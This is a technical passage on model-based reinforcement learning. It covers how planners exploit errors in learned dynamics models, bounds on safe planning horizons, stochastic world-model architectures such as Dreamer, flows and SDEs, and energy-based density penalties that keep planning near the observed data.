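A planner tends to choose action sequences that its model overrates. Suppose it compares 100 sequences that are actually equally good, and the model's estimate of each sequence's value has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one is about 2.5 too high. With 1,000 sequences, it is about 3.2 too high. Comparing more sequences therefore makes the prediction for the chosen one less accurate, even though the model has not changed.

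Usually some sequences really are better than others. If their true values have variance τ² and the errors have variance e², both Gaussian, then on average a share

e² / (τ² + e²)

of the winner's predicted advantage is error. With equal variances, half of the advantage is imaginary. The planner still does better than if it chose at random, but it does worse than it expects.

Drift makes the selection more harmful, because errors are usually largest in unfamiliar states. Suppose 90 of the 100 sequences stay in familiar states, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten lead to unfamiliar states, where the standard deviation is 1. If all the sequences are equally good, the planner will choose one of the ten about 99% of the time. It doesn't need to detect that the model is wrong for this to happen. The machine with feedback data is an example with a single error. The model predicts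 that deviations fade without control, so the planner avoids the effort of controlling them.

Janner and colleagues looked for this problem in MBPO. On the hopper task, a trained policy's returns in the model correlated highly with its returns in the real environment, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. They suggest that short rollouts leave the policy fewer errors to rely on. These results are good evidence against large overestimates on those tasks. But the comparison covers policies that training had already produced, and a planner can also go wrong when a model ranks two policies in the wrong order.

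### When a model reverses the ranking of policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in terms of this ranking. A learned model and the true dynamics are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π', such that π has the higher expected return in the model and π' has the higher expected return in reality. The definition depends only on the order of the returns, not their size, so a model that halves every return is inaccurate but not exploitable. The deterministic model of the fork was exploitable because it ranked the fork ahead of an action that was really better.

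The paper's main theorem states that such reversals are nearly inevitable. It requires four conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The set of policies contains an open set, which means at least one policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly.
- Neither the model nor reality gives every policy the same return.
- The model and reality do not rank all the policies identically.

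Under these conditions, the ranking of at least one pair of policies is strictly reversed. The theorem applies to the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, and to smaller sets that might seem safer, such as all nearly optimal policies or all nearly deterministic ones.

The proof compares how the two returns change when the policy changes slightly. If the direction that raises the return fastest differs between the model and reality, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, which gives a reversed pair. To avoid reversed pairs, the two directions must agree throughout the open set. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement in one small region implies the same ranking everywhere. The fourth condition rules out identical rankings.

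The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. An imperfect model is not exploitable if it ranks every policy correctly, although this is hard to achieve when there are many policies. The theorem also does not cover finite sets of policies, such as a fixed list of 100 candidates that a planner compares. Where it does apply, it guarantees only that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Those two policies may be almost identical, with returns that differ by a millionth, and the optimizer may never choose between them.

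### The safe horizon

The paper introduces a tolerance ε to exclude negligible reversals. A reversal counts only if one policy scores more than ε higher than the other in the model but more than ε lower in reality. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 1 is the most that an agent can earn in one step.

Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model and reality over all states and actions, and let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon. A sharper form of the simulation lemma limits the error in any policy's return to

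B = h − h / (1 + (h−1)δ).

The first term is the return of an agent that earns 1 at every step. The second is its return if each transition has a probability δ of ending all further reward. B is therefore the loss if every disagreement between the model and reality is as harmful as possible.

A reversal beyond the tolerance requires errors in the returns of two policies that add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so no such reversal can occur while B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

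H(ε, δ) = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest distance δ | Example | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Highest γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | A nearly perfect model | 101 steps | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | A model that misplaces 1% of the probability | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | A point prediction that is right 90% of the time | About 4 steps | 0.76 |
| 1 | A point prediction under continuous noise | 2 steps | 0.50 |

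At the common setting of γ = 0.99, a point prediction that is right 90% of the time would need a tolerance of about 91, when the highest possible return is 100. One badly modelled state is enough to cause this, because δ is the largest distance, not the average.

The last row of the table is an extrapolation, since the paper proves its results only for finite numbers of states. The value δ = 1 is also the same whether the noise moves a robot by a millimetre or a metre. If an engineer divides the positions into a finite number of cells, δ depends on the cells' width. For Gaussian noise centred in a cell four standard deviations wide, a prediction of that cell is wrong about 5% of the time, so δ is about 0.05. For a cell one standard deviation wide, δ is about 0.62.

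The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, so a model may still work beyond it. In the linear system with quadratic cost, a deterministic model also has δ = 1, yet it leads to the best action at any horizon. The guarantee must also cover tasks in which every wrong transition does the most possible harm, and the paper constructs one that reaches the limit exactly. In that task, one of two actions risks a permanent loss of all reward, and the model mistakes the safe action for the risky one.

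Ordinary errors can do much less damage than the bound allows. The paper compares several models of a three-state task at γ = 0.9. A model with δ = 0.81 could reverse the ranking by at most 0.66, although the bound allowed 8.79. A model with a smaller δ, 0.64, could reverse it by 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. A third had δ = 0.14 and ranked all the tested policies correctly. The size of δ alone therefore does not show which model is more dangerous, because the damage also depends on where the errors occur and how serious their consequences are.

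Shortening the horizon to stay within the guarantee makes the agent discount distant outcomes heavily. With an effective horizon of two steps, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.001, so a robot would mostly ignore a ledge at that distance. A useless model can also satisfy the definition. If a model gives every policy the same return, it never ranks the worse of two policies higher, so it is not exploitable. MBPO's model of the standing humanoid came close to this when it predicted rewards near zero, and the policy learned nothing from it.

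## Predicting a distribution over next states

Under continuous noise, a deterministic model stays at the maximum total variation distance from the true dynamics however long it trains, but a model that outputs a probability distribution can reduce this distance. Learning a distribution from samples is called density estimation. For a dynamics model, the distribution to learn is p(s' | s, a), the density of the next state given the current state and action. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) defines a world model in general as a predictive distribution of this kind, although its classification also includes deterministic dynamics.

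### How a predicted variance changes training

The simplest such model outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian. Like SGAT's forward model, it learns by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, which is log σ + (s' − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Gradient descent on this loss changes μ in proportion to (s' − μ)/σ², whereas gradient descent on squared error changes it in proportion to s' − μ. An error of 0.1 therefore gives a gradient for μ of magnitude 10 if σ is 0.1, but 0.1 if σ is 1. Training also increases σ where the errors are larger than σ and decreases it where they are smaller.

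Predicting a variance for each transition helps when some transitions are noisier than others, because the noisy ones no longer dominate the fit. But early in training, a network may predict a transition badly only because the motion is complicated, for example when a joint hits its stop. The loss then raises the predicted standard deviation σ there, which weakens the correction to the predicted mean μ, and the network may keep treating learnable motion as noise.

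Likelihood can also detect the fault that squared error missed in the fork. The table gives the average log-likelihood per transition in nats (natural-log units); higher is better.

| Prediction for the fork | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian at 0 with σ = 0.2 | −12.3 |
| The best single Gaussian, at 0 with σ = 1.02 | −1.44 |
| Gaussians at −1 and +1 with weights 0.1 and 0.9 | −1.01 |
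| Gaussians at −1 and +1 with equal weights | −0.50 |

Every distribution except the third has a mean of 0, so their means have the same squared error. The last row is the true distribution, so no model can score above −0.50 on average. The best single Gaussian scores 0.94 nats lower, which is the KL divergence between it and the true distribution. After ten transitions, the data are typically more than 10,000 times as probable under the correct mixture as under that Gaussian.

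The third row shows that a better likelihood doesn't always lead to a better plan. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the mixture scores better than any single Gaussian, but a planner using it to reach +1 would expect an average squared distance of 0.44, when the real average is 2.04.

### Mixtures, hidden variables and flows

A mixture density network outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each:

p(s' | s, a) = Σ wₖ(s, a) · N(s'; μₖ(s, a), σₖ²(s, a)).

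The weights are positive and sum to 1. To simulate a transition, the program picks one Gaussian according to the weights and draws a value from it. Two components are enough for the fork. Kégl and colleagues needed this kind of model when their pendulum's angle jumped between −π and π.

Moerland and colleagues consider mixtures tedious to train and unsuited to large states. Each Gaussian component over n variables needs n(n+1)/2 numbers to describe how they vary together. For a walking robot with 18 state variables this is 171 numbers, but for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels it is about 75 million. Leaving out the correlations within each component removes most of these numbers, but the component then no longer captures how the variables depend on each other. Fitting a separate mixture to each variable goes further, and the model will then predict that a ball that bounces to either (−1,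 −1) or (+1, +1) can also land at (−1, +1). Predicting the variables one after another, each given the previous ones, avoids this error but makes sampling slower.

A conditional variational autoencoder represents chance with a hidden variable z. During training, an encoder network sees the state, the action and the real next state, and outputs a distribution q over z. A decoder then predicts the next state from z, the state and the action. A third distribution, the prior p(z | s, a), does not depend on the next state, so it is available during planning, when the program draws z from it. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

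log p(s' | s, a) ≥ E_q[log p(s' | z, s, a)] − KL(q(z | s, a, s') ‖ p(z | s, a)).

In the fork, z could take two values, one for each branch. Given the branch, the decoder's prediction scores +0.19 nats on average. The encoder gives the branch taken a probability of almost 1, while the prior gives each branch ½, so the KL term subtracts log 2, or 0.69 nats. The total is −0.50, the same as for the correct mixture. Stochastic MuZero's chance codes work similarly, except that its encoder learns which outcomes matter for rewards, values and actions.

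The KL term causes a problem early in training. The decoder gains little from z at that point, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink the KL term by making the encoder match the prior. Then z carries no information, and the decoder learns to ignore it. Moerland and colleagues prevent this by setting a threshold of 0.07 for each dimension of z, below which reducing the KL term no longer lowers the loss.

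They tested several versions on the artificial function described earlier, which has one branch for low inputs, two in the middle and three for high inputs. Variational models reproduced all the branches and predicted the deterministic part correctly. Their average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, ranged from −0.29 to −0.48, and those with discrete hidden variables did best. A network that received random numbers as an extra input but had no encoder failed to converge and scored 4.49, because nothing in its training connected a particular random number with a particular outcome.

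In a second test, an agent moved through a 7 by 7 maze with two ghosts. One ghost chose uniformly among the available directions, while the other preferred to move sideways. The model with discrete hidden variables had the best likelihood on test data (2.20, against 2.52 for the continuous model), but the continuous model was closer to the true distribution (a KL divergence of 0.91, against 1.26). Moerland and colleagues could see no important difference in the predictions and concluded that the standard continuous version was a safe choice for problems of this size.

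A normalizing flow starts with a Gaussian variable and passes it through a series of invertible functions. If h turns z into s', the change-of-variables formula gives the exact density:

log p(s') = log p(z) − log |det ∂h/∂z|.

The determinant measures how much h stretches space around z. It takes a lot of computation for a general function, so designs such as RealNVP leave some variables unchanged at each layer and use them to scale and shift the rest, which reduces the determinant to a simple product. The likelihood is exact, but z must have as many dimensions as the state, which makes it harder to plan with a compact summary. These designs also have difficulty with separated outcomes. To turn one Gaussian into the fork, an increasing function has to stretch the middle until almost no probability remains between the branches, which requires a slope of about 54,000 at the centre. Ordinary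 networks don't easily learn such a steep function.

### The Dreamer line

Agents that learn from images usually predict a compact latent state instead of pixels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) as the workhorse of this field and traces it from an agent called PlaNet through three versions of Dreamer. An RSSM divides the latent state into a deterministic part h and a random part z:

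1. A recurrent network computes hₜ from hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and the last action. This is the model's memory.
2. A prior network predicts a distribution over zₜ from hₜ alone.
3. During training, a posterior network also sees the current observation and outputs a more precise distribution over zₜ.
4. Other networks use hₜ and zₜ to predict the reward, whether the episode continues and, in most versions, the image.

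An RSSM is in effect a conditional variational model applied at each time step. When the agent practises inside the model, there are no observations, so the program draws each zₜ from the prior. In the fork example, hₜ would be the same for both outcomes and zₜ would determine the branch. Because zₜ feeds into hₜ₊₁, the rest of the simulated run stays in that branch. A deterministic model would instead continue from 0.

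The distribution over z can be Gaussian or categorical. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that DreamerV3 uses categorical variables and KL balancing, which separately controls how far the prior moves towards the posterior and how far the posterior moves towards the prior. Moving the posterior towards the prior makes latent states easier to predict, but it can also make the model discard random details. Reconstructing the image counteracts this, but it may do little to preserve an important object that occupies very few pixels. Having a random component therefore doesn't guarantee that a model predicts the right amount of randomness. In the STORI experiments, the error in DreamerV3's predicted variance rose more than two-hundredfold when random events were added to Breakout.

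Versions from 2026 mostly change how the latent state relates to the image. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes the image decoder and instead matches a linear projection of the latent state to the encoder's features for the current image. NE-Dreamer predicts the next image's features, according to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), which compares both methods with DreamerV3. All three keep the RSSM's recurrent latent dynamics. *NashDreamer* (2026) applies the same architecture to two-player games with hidden information and treats a chance event, such as a deal of cards, as part of a random transition.

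Dreamer 4 is a larger break. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the RSSM with a transformer that generates each new frame, in compressed form, by a method related to diffusion models. These models learn to turn random noise into data. In the version called flow matching, training mixes a data point x₁ with Gaussian noise x₀,

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁,

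and a network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from the mixed point x_τ and the level τ. To generate a sample, the program starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and follows the predicted direction in small steps until τ reaches 1.

The network trains on squared error, so it still predicts an average, but taking many small steps produces a distribution. In the fork, the starting noise contains no information about the outcome, so the best first prediction of x₁ is 0. A program that covered the whole distance in one step would land on 0 every time, just like a deterministic model. With small steps, the point drifts to one side, and the prediction changes with it. Halfway along, a point at 0.5 belongs to the +1 branch with a probability of about 0.87, so the best prediction is about 0.75. By the end, the point has settled in one branch, determined by the starting noise.

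Diffusion takes a lot of computation, since typical models need 64 or more steps for each sample. Dreamer 4 needs only four. Its network receives the desired step size as an extra input and learns to make one large step match two steps of half the size. A planner that tested 1,000 sequences of ten actions would still need 40,000 passes through the network for each decision, compared with 10,000 for a Gaussian model. Dreamer 4 avoids this search by training a policy inside the model beforehand. Errors can also build up from frame to frame, so Hafner and colleagues train the network to predict the clean frame instead of the direction toward it. When generating new frames, they also slightly corrupt the earlier frames the network receives, so that it tolerates small flaws in them.

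Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so the result is strong evidence that a policy can learn from sampled futures over long periods. It is much weaker evidence that modelling process noise helps, because it doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of a larger and more accurate model.

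### A canoe near a waterfall

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested the link between likelihood and control more directly. Their model is

s' = f(s, a, z; W) + ε,

where z is a random input, W is the network's weights and ε is a small amount of Gaussian noise. Because z passes through the whole network, it can produce several peaks or a spread that changes with the state. The network is Bayesian, meaning that it has a probability distribution over W instead of one fixed set of weights. Sampling z represents aleatoric uncertainty, and sampling W represents epistemic uncertainty.

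Training requires inferring both the weights and the value of z behind each recorded transition. These can't be calculated exactly, so Depeweg and colleagues fit a Gaussian approximation by minimizing an α-divergence, one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. As α approaches 0, this becomes variational Bayes, which tends to fit one peak of the true distribution. When α is 1 or more, the approximation tends to cover the whole distribution. Setting α to 0.5 is a compromise.

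Their main test was Wet-Chicken, a benchmark from 1994. A canoeist paddles on a river 5 units long and 5 wide that ends in a waterfall. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the edge, so it pays to stay close, but a canoeist who goes over starts again at the beginning of the river. If x is the position across the river and y the position along it, the next position along it is

y' = y + (a − 1) + v + (3.5 − v)τ, with v = 3x/5,

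where a is the paddling action between −1 and 1, and τ is a random number between −1 and 1. A value above 5 means a fall, which resets both coordinates to 0, and a value below 0 becomes 0.

For a canoeist at x = 2.5 and y = 4.5 who chooses a = 0, the formula gives 5 + 2τ. Half the time the canoe goes over the edge and returns to 0, and otherwise it ends up between 3 and 5. The average is 2, a position the canoe cannot reach in one step. Since the reward is linear in y, a model that predicts 2 gets the next reward right. It goes wrong on the step after that, because it plans from the middle of the river when the canoeist is actually either at the start or close to the edge.

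Each model learned from 2,500 random transitions. Depeweg and colleagues then trained a policy by averaging over simulated five-step runs. The table gives averages over five repetitions. The Gaussian process is a standard statistical method that also predicts a Gaussian distribution.

| Model | Squared error | Log-likelihood | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.289 | −1.755 | −2.71 |
| Random input, variational Bayes | 1.347 | −1.140 | −2.67 |
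| Random input, α = 0.5 | 1.347 | −1.057 | −2.37 |
| Random input, α = 1 | 1.359 | −1.070 | −2.42 |
| Gaussian process | 1.359 | −1.722 | −3.05 |

A near-optimal reference policy scored −2.34, so the policy from the α = 0.5 model had little room for improvement. Choosing the model by likelihood would have given the best policy, while choosing the one with the smallest squared error would have given the second-worst.

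However, the random input alone was not enough. The variational Bayes network had the same input, and its likelihood was much closer to the best model's than to the plain network's, but its policy was hardly better than the plain network's. In a separate test with two equally likely curves, Depeweg and colleagues deliberately left out the step that infers z for each data point. Variational Bayes then produced a single peak, while α = 0.5 still found both curves.

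Two industrial tasks gave similar but less decisive results. One used 40,000 sensor readings from a real gas turbine, though the team tested the policies in a model of the turbine and created the apparent noise by hiding some of its inputs. The plain network again had the lowest squared error, but its policy scored −0.65, compared with −0.41 for α = 0.5. On a simulated industrial plant, the plain network's policy scored −183.5, the best policy −171.1 and the reference policy −145.5. In all these comparisons, the random-input networks also had uncertain weights, so their gains over the plain network may not come only from modelling noise.

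### Adding noise to a differential equation

Physical systems move continuously, and a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) reflects this by learning the rate at which the state changes. A program then calculates the path from that rate. A neural stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds a random term:

ds = f(s, a)dt + g(s, a)dw.

The drift f is the average rate of change, dw is a tiny Gaussian disturbance, and the diffusion g sets the size of that disturbance in each state. Han and colleagues' cartpole models were of these two types, one with only the average motion and one with a random component. In the full study, first published in a journal in October 2025, the team trained the drift on squared error, froze it, and then trained g against a second network that learned to distinguish simulated paths from real ones. Fixing the drift first made this adversarial training more stable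 and prevented a growing spread from weakening the learning of the average motion.

The team made four normally deterministic tasks stochastic by adding independent noise at every step:

| Task | Source of noise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Force on the cart | 1 |
| Swimmer | Stiffness of the first joint | 500 |
| Hopper | Wind | 5 |
| Walker2d | Wind | 5 |

For the last three tasks, they also hid some positions or some velocities, which gave nine settings in all. They ran the differential equation in a latent space to handle the hidden variables. The controller combined MPC with SAC, which also served as the model-free baseline. They used the model only to choose promising actions to try, and trained the policy on the real transitions that followed.

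Policies that used SDEs generally learned faster and performed better by the end of training than those that used ODEs, and the latent SDE had the best final performance across the settings. The SDE methods needed fewer real steps than SAC on the hopper and the walker, but not on the swimmer. Han and colleagues suggest that looking ahead may help more when a fall ends the episode, as it does for the hopper and walker, but they note that other explanations are possible.

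How well MBPO did relative to the latent SDE depended on the amount of noise. With full information, the two did about equally well on the walker, where the wind was fairly weak and MBPO simulated only one step at a time. MBPO learned more slowly on the hopper, where its simulations grew to as many as 15 steps, and it did worse on the swimmer even with one-step simulations. When some variables were hidden, it failed completely on the hopper, because its model could not predict when a fall would end the episode and the policy exploited those errors.

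These results provide little evidence about how SDEs compare with other ways of predicting a distribution, because MBPO's networks also output Gaussians. A more important difference may be that MBPO trains its policy on simulated transitions, while the SDE method trains its policy on real ones. The comparison between SDEs and ODEs better isolates the effect of the model, since both used the same controller.

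That controller also favours lucky runs when the model is stochastic, because it simulates at least 1,000 runs, once each, and takes the first action of the one with the highest return. Training the policy on real outcomes probably limits this bias, because the policy soon learns the real reward of an action that only looked good by chance.

Han and colleagues used one SDE calculation step for each time step of the simulator, so the random part of each change is Gaussian. Only the network that converts the result into a prediction could turn it into a distribution with two peaks. They also expect SDE models to struggle with sudden jumps and resets, and to offer little advantage when the noise is very weak.

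### Code for the rules and a graph for chance

Many systems are only partly random. In the shop example, the stock after a delivery follows from simple arithmetic, and only the number of customers is uncertain. Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *CASSANDRA*, model the two parts separately. If d stands for the deterministic variables and x for the random ones, then

p(d', x' | d, x, a) = p(d' | d, x, a) · p(x' | d', d, x, a).

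A large language model reads a description of the environment and writes a program for the first factor. The system tests the program on recorded transitions, generates several possible corrections for each error, and keeps a correction only if it also improves predictions on other transitions. For the second factor, the system builds a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The language model proposes initial graphs. A search then adjusts them to fit the data, penalizing extra arrows and favoring graphs that the language model rates as plausible.

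Small neural networks then predict the distribution of each random variable given the variables that point to it. For continuous variables, they predict quantiles, the values below which a given share of outcomes falls. For example, to learn the 90% quantile, training penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Predicting quantiles requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

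The first test used a simulated coffee shop that an agent ran for 50 days. The planner used the simulator's rules for the deterministic effects, so the agents differed only in how they modelled random effects.

| Model of the random variables | Final budget |
|---|---|
| Learned graph (CASSANDRA) | 9,951 ± 820 |
| Each variable predicted independently | 4,853 ± 3,689 |
| Search from a random graph, without the language model | 1,670 ± 1,475 |
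| Variables in a random order, each depending on earlier ones | 988 ± 698 |

The prediction errors of the four models were not quite statistically the same for every variable, though Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe them that way. The typical error in the number of customers was 37.0 with independent predictions and 32.6 with CASSANDRA. The model with a randomly ordered graph had the smallest error, 30.3, but earned the least money, so average error was a poor guide to planning performance. Independent predictions can be accurate for each variable and still produce impossible days, such as one with very satisfied customers and hardly any visitors.

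In a more complex theme-park simulator, 95% of CASSANDRA's runs avoided bankruptcy for 50 days, compared with 29% for independent predictions and 47% for the randomly ordered graph. The planner evaluated each sequence of actions over repeated random simulations, so it was less likely to choose one that had succeeded only by luck. However, the training data came from a planner with access to the true simulator, which a real business wouldn't have. The random variables also have to be identified in advance. If someone wrongly lists a random variable as deterministic, the program will predict a single value for it instead of a distribution.

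### Missing noise and missing data

A model cannot learn noise that is absent from its training data, however flexible its predicted distribution. If a simulator always moves from a given state to exactly 0.5 and the network predicts a mean of 0.5, each tenfold reduction in the predicted standard deviation σ raises the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats, without limit. Programmers often set a lower bound on σ for numerical stability, but that bound then determines the predicted spread, whatever the noise in the real system. With σ at 0.001, an ordinary disturbance of 0.05 would be 50 standard deviations from the prediction. SGAT learned a useful spread because Desai and colleagues trained its forward model on transitions from the noisy target environment.

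Rare outcomes cause a milder version of this problem. An outcome with a probability of 0.01 is absent from a sample of 100 transitions about 37% of the time. When it is absent, training does not push the mixture to give it any weight, even if it is the fall that the planner most needs to avoid.

The fit also becomes unreliable away from the training data. Moerland and colleagues drew the states for their first maze test from the whole grid, because an agent that never visits one corner cannot learn what happens there. When they later trained the model on an agent's own experience, its predictions were good along the agent's route, where the data were. They warn against trusting a model too early or extrapolating too far.

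Predicting a variance does not solve this, because the network extrapolates σ in the same way as μ. Suppose a model of the machine from the previous section was trained on data between −0.3 and 0.3, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. Given a state of 2, it may still predict a σ of 0.05, although it has no examples from that region. A planner that receives only the predicted distribution cannot distinguish this guess from an estimate based on thousands of nearby transitions.

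## Using the density of observed transitions to restrain the planner

A density model of the recorded data can show when a dynamics model is predicting with little data to support it. If the machine's recorded states follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.11, the log density at a state of 2 is about 165 lower than at 0. A planner that takes log density into account will tend to stay near the data.

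The planner still uses a dynamics model, which can even be deterministic. A separate density-estimation network scores how closely each imagined transition resembles the observed ones, and the planner weighs this score against the predicted reward.

### A penalty for unfamiliar transitions

Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, add the score directly to the planning objective. Their planner looks for the actions that maximize

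Σ [r(s, a) + α log p(s, a, s')],

where the sum runs over the planned steps, p is the density of the training transitions, and α determines how much familiarity counts relative to reward. With α = 0 the planner ignores the density. With a very large α it chooses whatever most resembles the data, even if the reward is poor.

The log density splits into two parts:

log p(s, a, s') = log p(s, a) + log p(s' | s, a).

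The first part is low if the data rarely contain this action in this state, which means the model had few examples to learn from. The second is low if the predicted next state rarely follows this state and action, even when the two are common in the data. A low total can therefore indicate distribution shift, an implausible prediction or both.

A density has to integrate to 1, and for transitions with dozens of dimensions nobody can compute the normalizing constant. The planner doesn't need it. Write x for the whole transition and let

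p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

The log density of a transition x = (s, a, s') is log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, where E is the energy, which is low for familiar transitions, and Z is the normalizing constant. Since Z is the same for every transition, the log Z term shifts the scores of all plans of equal length by the same amount. The planner can therefore maximize Σ [r(s, a) − αE(s, a, s')] and choose the same plan as it would using α log p(s, a, s') in place of −αE(s, a, s').

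### Learning the density by removing noise

A network can learn about the density of its data by learning to remove noise from them. Take a recorded transition x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get y. A network that sees only y and learns to recover x with squared error will return the conditional mean, E[x | y]. The density of the noisy points is

p(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) dx.

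Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to y produces a factor of (x − y)/σ², so

∇p(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) (x − y)/σ² dx = p(y) · (E[x | y] − y)/σ².

Dividing by p(y) and rearranging gives the best possible denoiser:

g(y) = y + σ²∇log p(y).

The correction g(y) − y points in the direction where the log density rises fastest, towards regions with more data. For example, if the original values and the noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then ∇log p(y) = −y/2 and the best guess is half the noisy value.

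A denoising autoencoder (DAE) is a network trained in this way. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, subtracts α‖g(x) − x‖² from the predicted return. Far from the data, the DAE's correction, g(x) − x, is large, so the plan's score drops.

However, the size of this correction measures the slope of the log density, not its value. The slope is zero both at a peak and at the bottom of a valley between two peaks. An optimizer such as the cross-entropy method (CEM) needs the value because it only compares the scores of candidate plans.

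The deep energy estimator network (DEEN), which the second paper uses, provides it. The network outputs the energy E(y) as a single number, and the program obtains its gradient by backpropagation. Because ∇log p = −∇E, the denoising identity says that the best guess for x is y − σ²∇E(y), and training minimizes the average of

‖x − y + σ²∇E(y)‖².

Each training step has to differentiate through a derivative, which takes more computation, but the planner gets both an energy for ranking plans and a gradient for improving them.

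Both networks learn the density of the noisy data, which is a blurred version of the original data's density. Blurring fills the gaps between neighbouring samples, which helps when data are scarce, but it can also fill a real gap between two outcomes.

### The fork under a density penalty

Neither paper works through a case with two separate outcomes, so the figures below for the fork are illustrative calculations, not published results. The table compares the average outcome, 0, which cannot occur, with a typical real outcome, +1. The log densities are for the next state given the state and action.

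| Signal | Predicted state 0 | Real outcome +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log density, no blurring | −11.8 | 0.0 |
| Log density, blurred with noise of 0.2 | −5.9 | −0.3 |
| Log density, blurred with noise of 0.9 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Squared DAE correction, noise of 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A density over full transitions is clearly low for the average. A density over states and actions alone does not reveal the problem, because the state and action are the same in both columns. It can reveal it one step later, when the planner feeds 0 back into the model as an unfamiliar state, but only if the plan continues and other transitions in the data rarely lead to 0.

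The last row shows the weakness of the DAE. Its best guess for a point exactly between the branches is, by symmetry, that same point. The correction is therefore zero, and a planner that relies on it would treat the impossible state as perfectly familiar. The energy also fails when the blurring is heavy. Boney and colleagues used noise between 0.1 and 0.9 depending on the task, although their units are not directly comparable with the fork's.

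In the earlier example, the controller was meant to bring the system to 0 and wrongly chose the fork over an action leading to 0.5. Suppose that both actions are equally common in the data and that the second one's outcomes also have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the log density at their centre is 0.7. The density term then gives the second action an advantage of 12.5α. The fork's predicted advantage without that term is 0.25, so the controller chooses the second action for any α above 0.02.

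The density term can also make the planner choose the worse action. Suppose the fork gives a reward of 1 wherever it lands and the other action gives 0.5. The planner should choose the fork, and without the density term it would, even with a deterministic model, as long as the reward function is correct. But with α above 0.04, the density term outweighs the difference in reward and the planner chooses the other action. The data may contain thousands of examples of the fork, but the planner still avoids it, only because its outcome is random and the model cannot represent that.

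A dynamics model that samples from the correct distribution reduces this unfair penalty but doesn't remove it. Averaged over real outcomes, the log density is −0.50 for the fork and 0.19 for the other action, so the gap shrinks from 12.5 to 0.69, and the planner keeps choosing the fork until α exceeds 0.72. The remaining penalty is on randomness itself, so it mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Doubling the standard deviation of Gaussian noise lowers the average log density by 0.69 in one dimension and by 12.5 across all 18 variables of a walking robot.

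### Results on simulated robots

To test the penalty on its own, the first team trained the PETS ensemble on the half-cheetah task for 300 episodes and then changed only the planner. The team averaged its results over three trained models, with five episodes for each. Boney and colleagues later added the result for DEEN. Adam is an optimizer that follows gradients through the model.

| Planner | Average return |
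|---|---|
| CEM without a penalty | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM with DAE | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam with DAE | 12,796 ± 2,716 |
| CEM with DEEN | 13,052 ± 2,814 |

Without a penalty, Adam failed completely, because its plans drove the simulator into unstable states. This failure is the clearest sign that the penalty limits model exploitation, since a better optimizer is also better at finding a model's errors.

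The gains for CEM are less certain. Returns rose by 18% with DAE and 19% with DEEN, but the spreads overlap widely. If they are standard deviations over 15 independent episodes, the gain from DEEN is about two standard errors. Episodes that share a model are not fully independent, which would weaken the evidence further. The 85-point difference between DAE and DEEN is far too small to show which is better. It also reflects a change in input as well as method, because in these tasks the DAE scored state-action pairs while DEEN scored full transitions.

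The penalty did not improve planning with pre-trained models on three other tasks, Cartpole, Reacher and Pusher. The reason may be the one Boney, Di Palo and colleagues give for Cartpole, where the model was already accurate after a few episodes and the planner stayed within the data. This is a more likely explanation than low-dimensional action spaces, which Boney and colleagues attribute to these tasks, because the first paper lists seven action dimensions for Reacher and Pusher and six for the half-cheetah.

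Their simulated chemical reactor shows that unrestrained planning can also fail when there are few controls. The controller adjusted three valves and had to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour while keeping the pressure below a limit. They trained a recurrent network on about half a million steps of operation, then used Adam to plan 300 steps, or 30 hours, ahead. Without a penalty, the plan changed the valves abruptly, the simulated plant departed from the network's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit. With the DAE penalty, the plant reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than with controllers designed by an engineer. The DAE scored windows of five successive measurements and valve settings, so it could detect implausible changes over time.

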